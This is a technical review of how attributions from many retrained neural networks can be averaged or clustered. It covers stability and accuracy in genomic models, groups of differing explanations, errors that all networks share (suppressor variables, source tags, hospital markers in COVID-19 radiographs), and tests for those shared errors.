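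On the real data, which cover 285 patients and more than 130 drug pairs, boosted trees predicted best in 53 of 60 comparisons. The team therefore used boosted-tree models and no neural networks, adding models to the ensemble until the attributions stopped changing, for a total of 100. Many of the highest-ranked genes relate to how far a blood cell has matured. To check this, the team took genes that distinguish immature from mature blood cells in an independent dataset and correlated their activity with the measured drug effects. Some drug pairs, including many with venetoclax, worked better together in samples with more mature cells, and others worked better in samples with more immature cells. This check does not use the models, although it uses the same patients' drug measurements.

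### Stability and accuracy for genetic variants

Using an average as the reference answer also assumes that what networks agree on tends to be correct. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, start from the similar hypothesis that true associations should not depend on the training run. They measured stability and accuracy separately, so their results give some idea of whether the two are correlated.

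Reynolds and Pan's networks predict a person's height from more than half a million single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ. The data come from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank. Each SNP enters the network as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the rarer variant the person carries. They computed each SNP's global importance from the local attributions for about 33,000 people in the test set.

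To measure how many true signals a method finds, the team added 400 artificial SNPs, generated to correlate weakly with the participants' heights. The effect was additive in 100 of them, so each copy counted equally; dominant in another 100, where one copy was enough for the full effect; and recessive in another 100, where two copies were needed. The last 100 formed 50 epistatic pairs, in which only the combination of the two SNPs mattered. Recall is the share of these 400 that appear among the top 1% of all SNPs.

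To estimate precision, they gave another network a decoy for every real SNP, made by shuffling the values among participants so that they no longer had anything to do with height. If as many useless real SNPs as decoys reach the top of the ranking, the precision is:

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group / real SNPs in the top group)

A precision of 0.916 in the top 1% means that about 900 of the 11,703 highest-ranked SNPs were decoys.

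To measure stability, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks that differed in their starting weights and the order of the data. For each SNP, they divided the standard deviation of its importance across the networks by the mean to get the relative standard deviation (RSD), then took the median over all SNPs. A lower RSD means a more stable attribution. The table shows the results for input gradients, which they call Saliency, and for three methods that compare each person with a baseline, here the most common genotype. One of these, Gradient SHAP, estimates Shapley values from gradients at points between the baseline and the person's own data.

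| Method | With SmoothGrad | Median RSD | Recall, top 1% | Precision, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | No | 0.38 | 0.585 | 0.916 |
| Input gradients | Yes | 0.41 | 0.588 | 0.917 |
| Gradient SHAP | No | 0.45 | 0.403 | 0.768 |
| Gradient SHAP | Yes | 0.43 | 0.610 | 0.849 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 0.46 | 0.400 | 0.768 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.43 | 0.610 | 0.851 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.46 | 0.400 | 0.768 |
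| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 0.610 | 0.849 |

Plain input gradients were the most stable method and had practically the highest precision. The smoothed versions of the other three methods had slightly higher recall, almost entirely because they found more of the recessive SNPs (24%, against 15% for input gradients). All methods found every additive SNP and about a fifth of the epistatic ones. A conventional association study, which tests one SNP at a time with a linear model, found all the additive and 83% of the dominant SNPs but none of the others. Its overall recall of 0.46 was still higher than that of the three unsmoothed baseline methods.

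These three methods were both the least stable and the least accurate, so stability and accuracy broadly went together. But the three behave almost identically and hardly count as separate cases. All of them give a SNP a score of zero for anyone who has the most common genotype, which may be why they missed most of the dominant SNPs until SmoothGrad added noise to the inputs. An older study of DNA binding, *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* (2020), found a slight mismatch between stability and accuracy. In silico mutagenesis located the relevant nucleotides at least as accurately as Integrated Gradients but was marginally less stable.

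The RSD is also hard to interpret by itself. Reynolds and Pan average absolute values, so even a SNP whose score was pure noise around zero would have a positive mean. Its RSD would be about 0.76 if the noise followed a bell curve and was the same for every participant, and lower if the noise differed between participants and partly averaged out. Most of the SNPs included in the median probably have little to do with height, since precision falls to 0.36 or less in the top 20%. A low median may largely mean that the networks give small scores to the same SNPs. A supplementary table in the same paper gives the opposite order, with input gradients as the most variable method, perhaps because it lists standard deviations without dividing them by the mean.

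Reynolds and Pan compared the ten networks but did not combine them. By the square-root law, averaging the ten would lower the median RSD to between 0.12 and 0.14. Their results don't show whether averaging would also raise recall or precision, because they measured each on a single network. The precision estimate may be too high because people inherit neighbouring SNPs together. A real SNP can rank highly because it accompanies the one that affects height, and the estimate counts it as a success. Recall may also be too high, because the artificial SNPs had no such neighbours to compete with.

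### One network trained to reproduce an ensemble

Running ten networks for every sequence in a genome takes a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) trained one student network to imitate an ensemble of ten teacher networks. The student has the same design as each teacher and learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of the teachers' outputs for every training sequence. The standard deviation indicates how much those outputs differ. Training the student adds to the work of training the ten teachers, but once trained, it needs about 90% less computation than the ensemble.

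The team tested the method, called DEGU, on data about the activity of regulatory DNA in flies and in two human cell lines, and about the accessibility of human DNA to proteins. The students usually predicted better than networks trained in the ordinary way and often nearly as well as the ensemble, especially when there was little training data.

To judge the attributions, Zhou and colleagues assume that ensemble-averaged maps "best reflect the underlying biology", as Majdandzic and colleagues did for their ChIP-seq data (Koo co-wrote both papers). By this standard, the students did better than ordinary networks on every task, because their maps were closer to the teachers' average map. In one fly sequence shown in the paper, known motifs were also easier to recognise in a student's map.

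Some similarity is expected when a network is trained to copy an ensemble and scored on how closely it resembles that ensemble. But it was not guaranteed, because the students learned only the teachers' outputs, and the credit models showed that functions that agree on their predictions can have very different gradients. Imitating the outputs therefore transfers part of the explanation too. As with the 50-network average, this doesn't establish whether the teachers' shared explanation is right.

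The maps of ten students with different seeds also agreed more with each other than the maps of ten ordinary networks did, even after the team put all the scores on the same scale. But all the students seem to have learned from the same ten teachers. Another laboratory would train its own teachers, whose average would differ somewhat, so students from two laboratories would probably agree less than these did. A student can at least serve as the deployed model, so that its map explains the actual predictions.

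Zhou and colleagues also compared their networks with laboratory measurements, which do not depend on the ensemble. For the CAGI5 dataset, experimenters changed nucleotides in regulatory regions one at a time and measured the effect on activity. The team predicted each effect by subtracting the network's output for the original sequence from its output for the changed one. In silico mutagenesis uses the same calculation, so the comparison tests one kind of attribution directly against experimental data. The students' predictions generally correlated more strongly with the measurements than ordinary networks' predictions did, and more strongly still when the students also learned from altered sequences labelled by the teachers. The comparison covers only four regulatory regions in two cell lines, and it does not test the DeepSHAP and input-gradient maps that the team compared with the ensemble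 average.

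## When the explanations of retrained models fall into separate groups

Suppose ten retrained spam filters all block a message that contains the words "free" and "winner". Six filters give the two words attributions of (0.9, 0.1), and the other four give them (0.1, 0.9). Each filter depends mainly on one word, but the average, (0.58, 0.42), makes it look as if they depend on both to a similar degree. Deleting "winner" would hardly change the spam score in the first six filters but would sharply lower it in the other four.

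Training more filters would not correct this, because a thousand of them, divided in the same way, would have the same average. Reporting each word's standard deviation, 0.39, helps only a little, because a single group of filters with very noisy attributions could have the same one. With a linear attribution method, the average still explains the filters' averaged output, but anyone who wants to describe the individual filters has to look for groups before averaging.

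### How to look for groups

Clustering algorithms sort items into groups of similar ones. Researchers originally used one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), to sort a single model's explanations of many images. Separate groups then mean that the model uses different evidence for different images, such as the face in some pictures of cats and the tail in others. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* instead applies SpRAy to many networks' explanations of a single image. Because the image stays the same, any groups reflect differences between the networks, and an average across those groups can be misleading.

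A search for such groups can take six steps:

1. **Normalise.** Explain the same input in every network with the same method and settings, and divide each attribution by its length so that only the relative scores count.
2. **Compare all pairs**, for example by cosine similarity. Among the spam filters, this is 1 within each group and 0.22 between them. The mean over all 45 pairs is 0.58, which a single noisy group could also have, so the individual values matter.
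3. **Cluster.** One choice is k-medoids, which picks k of the attributions as centres, assigns the others to the most similar centre, and changes the centres until the total distance stops falling. Each centre is then a real network's attribution. The better-known k-means uses group averages as centres, and these may again match no network.
4. **Test the number of groups.** Simulate attributions that form one group with the same mean and spread as the real ones, and cluster them in the same way. Accept several groups only if the real attributions separate more clearly than almost all the simulated ones.
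5. **Train fresh networks** with new seeds and check that the same groups appear in similar proportions.
6. **Report** each group's central attribution, its share of the networks, and how much its members vary.

The fourth step is necessary because k-means always returns as many groups as the user requests. Researchers often choose the number with the silhouette, which compares an attribution's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

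s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 where groups overlap. But points spread evenly along a straight line, which form no groups, still average about 0.63 when cut into two halves. Similarly, when Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, shuffled the labels of gene data so that the models could learn nothing useful, the clustering procedure still returned two groups on average.

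Detecting small groups also requires many networks. If a group's true share is 10%, a sample of ten networks will include none of its members about a third of the time, and a sample of thirty about 4% of the time. Estimates of a group's share are also uncertain: if six filters out of ten fall into one group, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to about 80%.

SpRAy replaces the third and fourth steps by linking each map to its nearest neighbours and computing the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents these links. If the links form completely separate pieces, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. With real data, the user looks for a run of eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. This produced seven groups for a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, but all the maps came from one trained network with dropout left on. The groups therefore show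 how this network's explanation depends on which units are active, and maps from retrained networks might form other groups or none. For the 100 separately trained networks, the same team combined the maps pixel by pixel instead of clustering them.

### Groups that depend on the explainer or the tuning range

Separate groups may reflect different strategies that an average hides, or they may result from how the researcher explained, compared or tuned the models. Bensmail's method, EvoXplain, provides evidence on this because it applies two explainers to the same models. Most of the results are for logistic regression rather than neural networks. The models distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted 100 models that differed only in C, a setting that limits the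 size of the weights more strongly when it is smaller.

Logistic regression has a unique solution, so the seed does not affect the result. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly limited models were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than the others. Each model's explanation was its average attribution over 200 patients, which could hide groups that exist only for particular patients. Bensmail also trained a deep network and boosted trees with 100 seeds on each division.

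| Models | What varied | Groups with LIME | Groups with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | C | 2 in all 100 divisions | 2 in 19 divisions, 3 in 56, 4 or more in 25 |
| Deep network | Seed | 1 in all 100 | 1 in 21, a small second group in 79 |
| Boosted trees | Seed | 1 in all 100 | 1 in 99 |

For logistic regression, the number of groups clearly depended on the explainer. The explanations changed gradually as C increased, with most of the change spread over a 200-fold range of C under SHAP and a 1,000-fold range under LIME. The clustering algorithm divided this continuous path into pieces. The explanations at the two ends of this path did differ. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strongly limited models in 73 of the 100 divisions and never among those of the weakly limited ones. But the average cosine similarity between the two LIME groups was 0.83, so they were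 much closer together than the two groups of spam filters.

The groups' shares depended on the range of C used for tuning. The strongly limited group contained 32% of the models with the full range, 77% with a narrower range centred on C = 0.01, and none with one centred on C = 10. Because the researcher chooses the range, these percentages do not measure how common an explanation is in biology. A share across random seeds is easier to interpret because it estimates how often a fixed training procedure produces an explanation. That share can still change with the procedure, as it did for the vision transformers with inverted maps.

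The deep network is the most relevant case for consensus attributions, since its retrained versions differed only in their seeds. Their LIME explanations all fell into one group. Their SHAP explanations also formed a second group, which contained about three networks in a hundred on average and had attributions that pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the majority's. These few networks were practically as accurate as the majority, which suggests that they did not associate the same genes with healthy tissue instead of tumours, although their attributions could be read that way.

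A likely cause is that SHAP explained only the tumour logit. Each network computes one logit for "tumour" and one for "normal", and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Let x be the activity of one gene. If one network computes logits of 2x and 0, and another computes −x and −3x, the difference is 2x in both, so the two networks give every patient the same probability. But the gradient of the tumour logit is +2 in the first network and −1 in the second. LIME, which explained the probability, found no second group. Bensmail therefore warns that the reversed attributions do not establish that the genes' effects on the prediction are reversed. Explaining the difference between the logits would show whether they are.

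The choice of similarity measure can also create or remove groups. The spam filters form two groups when compared by their top word, but only one when compared by the overlap of their top two words, because every filter uses the same two words. Taking absolute values would probably hide the reversed networks in the gene study. The trousers experiment used absolute gradients, so it could not have detected groups that differ only in sign.

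Correlated features can produce an apparent set of groups without any difference in strategy. In an artificial test, Bensmail supplied two interchangeable copies of one signal along with features that were pure noise. The clustering procedure divided 50 models into five groups:

| Models in the group | Share of the signal's attribution on the first copy |
|---|---|
| 23 | 98% |
| 9 | 74% |
| 5 | 49% |
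| 9 | 32% |
| 4 | 5% |

All the models used the same signal and differed only in how they divided the credit between its two copies. The average share on the first copy is about 69%, close to the share in the table's second group, so the average here does resemble some real models. Adding the two copies' scores together before clustering would have removed the groups. Correlation between genes may similarly explain part of the pattern in the gene data. When Bensmail replaced the genes with 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of them, only one group remained. But this step also discarded most of the detail in the data, which alone could have made the explanations more alike.

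### Groups that correspond to different strategies

Research that groups networks without using any explainer provides better evidence for real strategies. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT on several text tasks. All the networks for a task started from the same pre-trained weights, and the seed determined only the starting weights of the final part and the order of the data.

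One task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A network that only checks for shared words would answer yes both times. The team used HANS, a test set with many sentence pairs on which simple rules like this fail, to identify such networks.

They grouped the networks by their training landscape. Let θ_A and θ_B be the complete weights of two networks. The networks on the straight line between them have the weights:

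θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,  0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The loss L is the network's error on ordinary validation data. A barrier separates the two networks if the loss on this line rises above a straight interpolation of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two networks as the highest barrier on any part of the line between them. Clustering by this distance gave two groups, and a network's position relative to them predicted how well it would do on the HANS pairs with shared words. Networks in the smaller group tended to rely on shared words. Those in the larger group took account of sentence structure, but were often misled when the second sentence was a complete phrase taken from the first. The groups also differed in how well they handled rearranged words when the task was to recognise duplicate questions.

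The grouping used only ordinary validation data, so its connection with HANS is good evidence that the groups differ in what they learned. Measuring plain distance between the weights gave similar groups, so the result does not depend entirely on the choice of measure. The groups also persisted as training continued. In the duplicate-question task, networks near the middle of a group became more firmly part of it, while some near the border moved to the larger group. Networks close to the border behaved a little more like the other group, so the distinction was not absolute. The groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary validation results.

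Juneja and colleagues did not compute attributions, and attributions might not have revealed the difference. A network that compares words and one that uses the sentence's meaning could both have high scores for "dog", "scared" and "cat", because word order has no score of its own. Networks whose attributions form a single group may therefore use different strategies. For networks trained from scratch, a loss barrier may only mean that the two networks have their hidden units in a different order. This is less of a concern for the BERT networks because they started from the same weights.

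Retraining can also miss a strategy. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made 5 × 5 pixel pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules. In every picture of class 1, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In class 2, neither was true. Small networks with different random starts consistently learned the corner rule. Clustering their attributions would have revealed only one group, although the other rule also worked.

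To find the other rule, Ross and colleagues trained networks in sequence. They marked the features with the largest gradients in the first network and trained the next one with an added penalty:

λ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

Here A_nd is 1 if the team marked feature d of picture n and 0 otherwise, p_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and the first sum runs over all pictures and features. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the new network from using the marked features. The second network learned the top-row rule. A third, penalised for using either rule, did no better than guessing. The team suggests that the corner rule may be easier to learn because the corners can match in only four ways, while the three top pixels can differ in 24.

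A group's share of the networks therefore reflects how easily training finds a strategy, which may have little to do with how well the strategy works. Ross and colleagues also found that networks mixed the two rules over a wide range of penalty settings. Even two clearly different rules can thus lead to a continuum of attributions, and an average between them may describe a network that training can produce. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, each network in the sequence relied on somewhat different words. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but accuracy on new posts was unstable, so some of these networks may not belong in the Rashomon set.

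Inputs on which two strategies give different answers can help show whether groups of models use different strategies. Given a picture with matching corners but without three different colours at the top, a network using the corner rule should choose class 1 and one using the top-row rule should choose class 2. Ordinary test data may contain no such inputs. In Bensmail's study, models from the two LIME groups made the same prediction in 99% of cases, and clustering by predicted probability found a single group in 97 of the 100 divisions. These models may behave differently on unusual samples, but until someone finds such samples, it is safer to report a range of explanations than two biological mechanisms.

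### How to report groups and scattered explanations

Averaging different explanations can have considerable drawbacks even when they don't form distinct groups. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 logistic regressions, covering ten values of C, and listed the top 50 genes. On average, the list shared 41 genes with the most similar of the 100 models, and no model had all 50 among its own top genes. In 43 of the 50 cases, the list combined genes typical of both ends of the path more fully than any of the averaged models did. None of the lists included HMGCS2.

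The range of C also affected which genes a laboratory would study next. Bensmail compared ranges centred on 0.01 and 10, removed the 25 genes common to both ends, and took the ten highest-ranked remaining genes from each. On average, the two shortlists shared only 2.4 genes. Keeping only genes that recurred in at least 70% of a researcher's models did not solve this problem. Under LIME, this rule produced a list of 24 genes, and at least one model contained all of them, but the list left out all 11 genes found only at the most strongly limited end. Requiring all models to agree would be stricter still.

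Explanations may still disagree when a clustering algorithm finds only one group. Bensmail also reconstructed a published procedure for predicting which tumours resist radiation and ran it on 20 random divisions of 915 samples. The explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 and did not form groups. Two models typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes, and the closest model's list contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list. The explanations differed just as much when they were computed for the same patients, so differences between patients did not cause the disagreement. When explanations are this scattered, choosing a few typical ones would be as arbitrary as averaging them, so the researcher should report that the procedure does not support a single list of genes.

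*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes two summary maps that need no clustering. The intersection map shows the 5th percentile of the networks' scores for each pixel, like the low-percentile maps of voltage faults. The union map shows the 95th percentile, so it includes pixels that only a few networks score highly. In a test with 100 separately trained networks and handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, 99.99% of the intersection map's positive scores were on the digit, but they covered little of it. The union map covered much more of the digit, but only 77% of its positive scores were there.

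These maps show which features most networks use and which only some use, but not which features the same network uses together. For the spam filters, the intersection is (0.1, 0.1) and the union is (0.9, 0.9), but the maps would be the same if some filters depended heavily on both words and others on neither. Reporting the two groups separately, as (0.9, 0.1) for 60% of the filters and (0.1, 0.9) for 40%, avoids this ambiguity.

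Someone who uses only one of the ten filters can estimate from the groups how likely its reason for blocking the message is to change after retraining. If the filter belongs to the larger group, the estimate is 40%, although with only ten filters the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

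## When every network learns the same misleading cue

Suppose all the spam in a training set came from one mail program, which adds an invisible line to every message. All ten retrained filters might give that line a high score, and their attributions would form a single tight group. The line would still be useless for recognising spam from other senders. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share, and close agreement among their attributions does not rule out such an error.

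### The error that averaging leaves

Let t be the score a feature deserves, given its real connection with the label. Network i gives it the score

s_i = t + b + e_i

Here b is the error that all the networks share, and e_i is the part that depends on the training run, with mean 0 and variance σ². The average over n independent networks differs from t by b plus the average of the e_i. Squaring this difference and taking the expected value gives:

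E[(consensus − t)²] = b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks as the square-root law predicts, but the first does not depend on n. The table shows the result for b = 0.3 and σ = 0.5.

| Networks | Expected squared error | Share due to b | Expected squared difference between two separate consensuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 26% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 64% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 97% | 0.005 |

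As more networks are averaged, separate consensuses agree more closely, but the error never falls below 0.09. Suppose the feature has no connection with the label, so that t is 0, and the e_i follow a bell curve. A single network's score for the feature is then negative 27% of the time, and that inconsistency could warn a reader. The average of 25 networks is negative only about once in 740 attempts, so the wrong score of 0.3 looks reliable.

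This applies only to data discovery. As an explanation of one particular filter, a high score for the invisible line is correct.

Shared errors can come from any part of the procedure that stays the same when the seed changes.

| Source | Example with spam filters | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | All the spam comes from one mail program | Use messages from elsewhere |
| Labels | The annotators marked every message with a link as spam | Ask other people to label a sample |
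| Architecture | The network reads only the first 500 words | Use a design without this limit |
| Pretraining | The original language model associates foreign names with fraud | Start from another model or from random weights |
| Attribution method | The method gives scores to words unrelated to spam | Use a method with different assumptions |

### A feature that every accurate model needs

An attribution method can give a large score to a feature that has no connection with the label, even when the model is perfect and the data contain no mistakes. Suppose a camera measures the brightness of a patch of skin. The label s is +1 for a pale patch and −1 for a dark one, but the lighting adds a disturbance d, so the camera records s + d. A second sensor measures only d. Since the lighting is unrelated to the skin, the second reading alone predicts the label no better than chance, but subtracting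 it from the first gives the exact label, (s + d) − d = s.

Statisticians call the second reading a suppressor variable. If the lighting varies enough to hide the difference between pale and dark skin, every accurate model must somehow subtract d. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) takes this structure from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that even the weights of a linear model can mislead in this way.

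The next table gives the Shapley values for two patches under bright light (d = 2), with a reference input of zero for both readings.

| Patch | First reading | Second reading | Output | Score of first reading | Score of second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 3 | 2 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| Dark | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

For the dark patch, the attribution makes the lighting look like the reason for the verdict. A thousand retrained copies of this model would give exactly the same scores, so their consensus would be stable. It would also be faithful, because changing only the second reading changes the output.

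Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has a correlation of c and standard deviations of v₁ and v₂. The weights of the best possible classifier then have the ratio:

w₂ / w₁ = −c · v₁ / v₂

If c is 0.8 and v₁ is three times v₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

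They derived formulas for the scores that popular methods produce in this case. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. Combining several of these methods would therefore preserve the error. Pixel flipping, a common faithfulness test similar to Xu and colleagues' masking test, also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, so a consensus that passes such a test may still highlight suppressors.

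The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use the correlations in the data as well as the model. The simplest, the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues proposed, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the camera example, the output is s. Its covariance with the first reading is Cov(s + d, s) = 1, and its covariance with the second is Cov(d, s) = 0. Researchers interested in the data could compute these patterns for each network and average them. But a pattern does not show how changing only one reading affects the output, so it is less suitable for explaining the model. It could also miss features that matter only in combination, such as the epistatic pairs of SNPs. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and left such interactions to later work.

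It is unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods, including SHAP and LRP, failed to reject them, but notes that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor has no effect on the target in the real world (dimming the light, for example, does not change anyone's skin), so these methods cannot answer causal questions.

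### Source tags and hospital markers

A shortcut predicts the label, but only in data collected in the same way. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in the corner that identifies their source.

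The team used LRP to explain two accurate classifiers. The one that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened its output considerably, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". For the other classifier, a fine-tuned neural network, LRP highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected the output.

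This comparison shows that different kinds of model can learn different cues from the same pictures. Averaging the two heatmaps would have hidden their disagreement, which was useful here. The comparison involved only one model of each kind, so it can't show whether retrained networks would share a shortcut.

The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the team filled out the others with artificial borders. On pictures of aeroplanes these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network used them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. The team missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only by clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy. Retraining with new random seeds would not change the borders, so the new networks would probably learn the same cue.

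DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, compared more models. They first assembled training data the way earlier teams had, taking 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis.

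A DenseNet-121 trained on these data did well on new radiographs from the same collections but lost half its performance on radiographs from a region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish radiographs also did much worse when tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region. The positive and negative groups still differed in when the radiographs were taken and how many hospitals supplied them.

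The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture, the shoulders, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative picture. In the negative picture, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive picture, they fell by 5.63. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker in the negative picture, and none did in the positive one.

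The team trained several copies of the main network on different random divisions of the data, along with two simpler models. One was AlexNet, an older convolutional network trained from random weights, and the other was a logistic regression on features from a network trained on ImageNet. Both simpler models also did much worse on outside data, so neither the DenseNet design nor ImageNet pretraining alone can explain the problem. However, the team compared these models by accuracy and did not combine their saliency maps, so the models may still have used different cues.

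A consensus map of the COVID-19 networks might have shown the markers more clearly than a single map did, and a radiologist would have recognised them as irrelevant. But a map would not reveal every shortcut. If the positive pictures are sharper, for instance, a network could use the sharpness of the lungs, and its map would highlight the region a doctor expects. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* addresses this with networks that can each detect only the one cue they were built for. If a sharpness detector can tell the positive pictures from the negative ones, other networks could use sharpness as a shortcut. These detectors found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public collection of radiographs, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

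### Agreement between different designs and datasets

Agreement between networks can still be useful even though they may share errors. Networks with different designs and training data probably share fewer errors than networks that differ only in their random seeds, so their agreement is better evidence about the world.

To see how much this can help, split the shared error into two parts. One varies from design to design with mean 0 and variance τ², and the other, β, is the same for all designs. With m designs and k seeds of each, the expected squared error is:

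β² + τ²/m + σ²/(mk)

If β² is 0.04 and τ² is 0.05, which add up to the earlier 0.09, then 25 seeds of one design have an expected squared error of 0.10, while five seeds of each of five designs, also 25 networks, have an error of 0.06. The formula also works for m datasets, but it assumes that the errors of different designs or datasets are independent. The 81 ImageNet classifiers of Li and colleagues differed in design but not in training data, so any misleading cue in ImageNet could have affected all of them.

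Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) take the argument much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If they are right, features that many different networks share should usually be real. Their evidence concerns representations, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs, rather than attributions. To compare two networks, they find each picture's nearest neighbours in both representations and compute the share that match. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. The team also compared language models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the matching pictures, and found that the language models that were better at modelling language resembled the vision models more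 closely.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons for expecting networks' representations to converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. That preference for simplicity could also lead networks to the same shortcut, since a tag in the corner may be easier to recognise than a horse. They say that shortcuts may be more efficient for special purposes, and limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. Most of the networks whose attributions researchers have combined do only one task, such as scoring loans or recognising birds, so the hypothesis offers little support for combining them.

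The similarity between language and vision models also reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a lot. It is well above chance, since with 10 neighbours among 1,024 picture-caption pairs, two unrelated representations would share about 0.01 of their neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accounted for chance more carefully. Some similarity measures increase with network size even when the representations have nothing in common, and choosing the best-matching pair of layers raises the result further. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only the amount by which the real value exceeded almost all the shuffled ones.

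After this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure that compares entire representations, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. The networks thus increasingly agree on which items are similar, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

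Other replies question whether similarity between representations shows that they reflect reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are aligned but rejects the claim that this reflects an underlying reality.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the objection most relevant to shortcuts. It argues that measures based on covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds the same way to horses and to source tags, its response could represent either "horse" or "horse or tag". As long as tags appear only on horse pictures, two networks could have the same neighbours in either case.

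Researchers can also check directly whether models make independent mistakes. If two models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, their errors are strongly correlated, although some of that correlation may arise only because certain cases are hard for any model. When there are more than two possible answers, it also helps to check how often the models give the same answer when both are wrong. This check would identify the models that tended to answer "right" on eye-test charts.

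Even when the models' prediction errors are independent, their attributions can still share errors. In the camera example, the models make no prediction errors, yet they all give the lighting a large score.

### Tests for a shared error

Finding out where a shared feature comes from requires changing something other than the seed. One option is to train networks on shuffled labels and use their consensus as a baseline. For example, if the real consensus combines 30 networks, a researcher could train 19 more sets of 30, shuffling the labels anew for each network, and combine each set in the same way. A feature with no connection to the label then has about a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher in the real consensus than in all 19 baselines. In a map with thousands of pixels, many would do so by chance, so each pixel's score should exceed the highest score anywhere in the baseline maps. Networks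 can memorise random labels, which may change the overall size of their scores, so the scores need to be put on the same scale before they are compared.

This baseline, which would require training 570 more networks, can reveal an architecture or attribution method that highlights the centre of every picture regardless of the label. It cannot reveal that the source tag is misleading, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both the tag and the horse. A suppressor such as the lighting would also be mistaken for a real feature. Subtracting the lighting doesn't help a network fit random labels, so the lighting would score low in the baseline.

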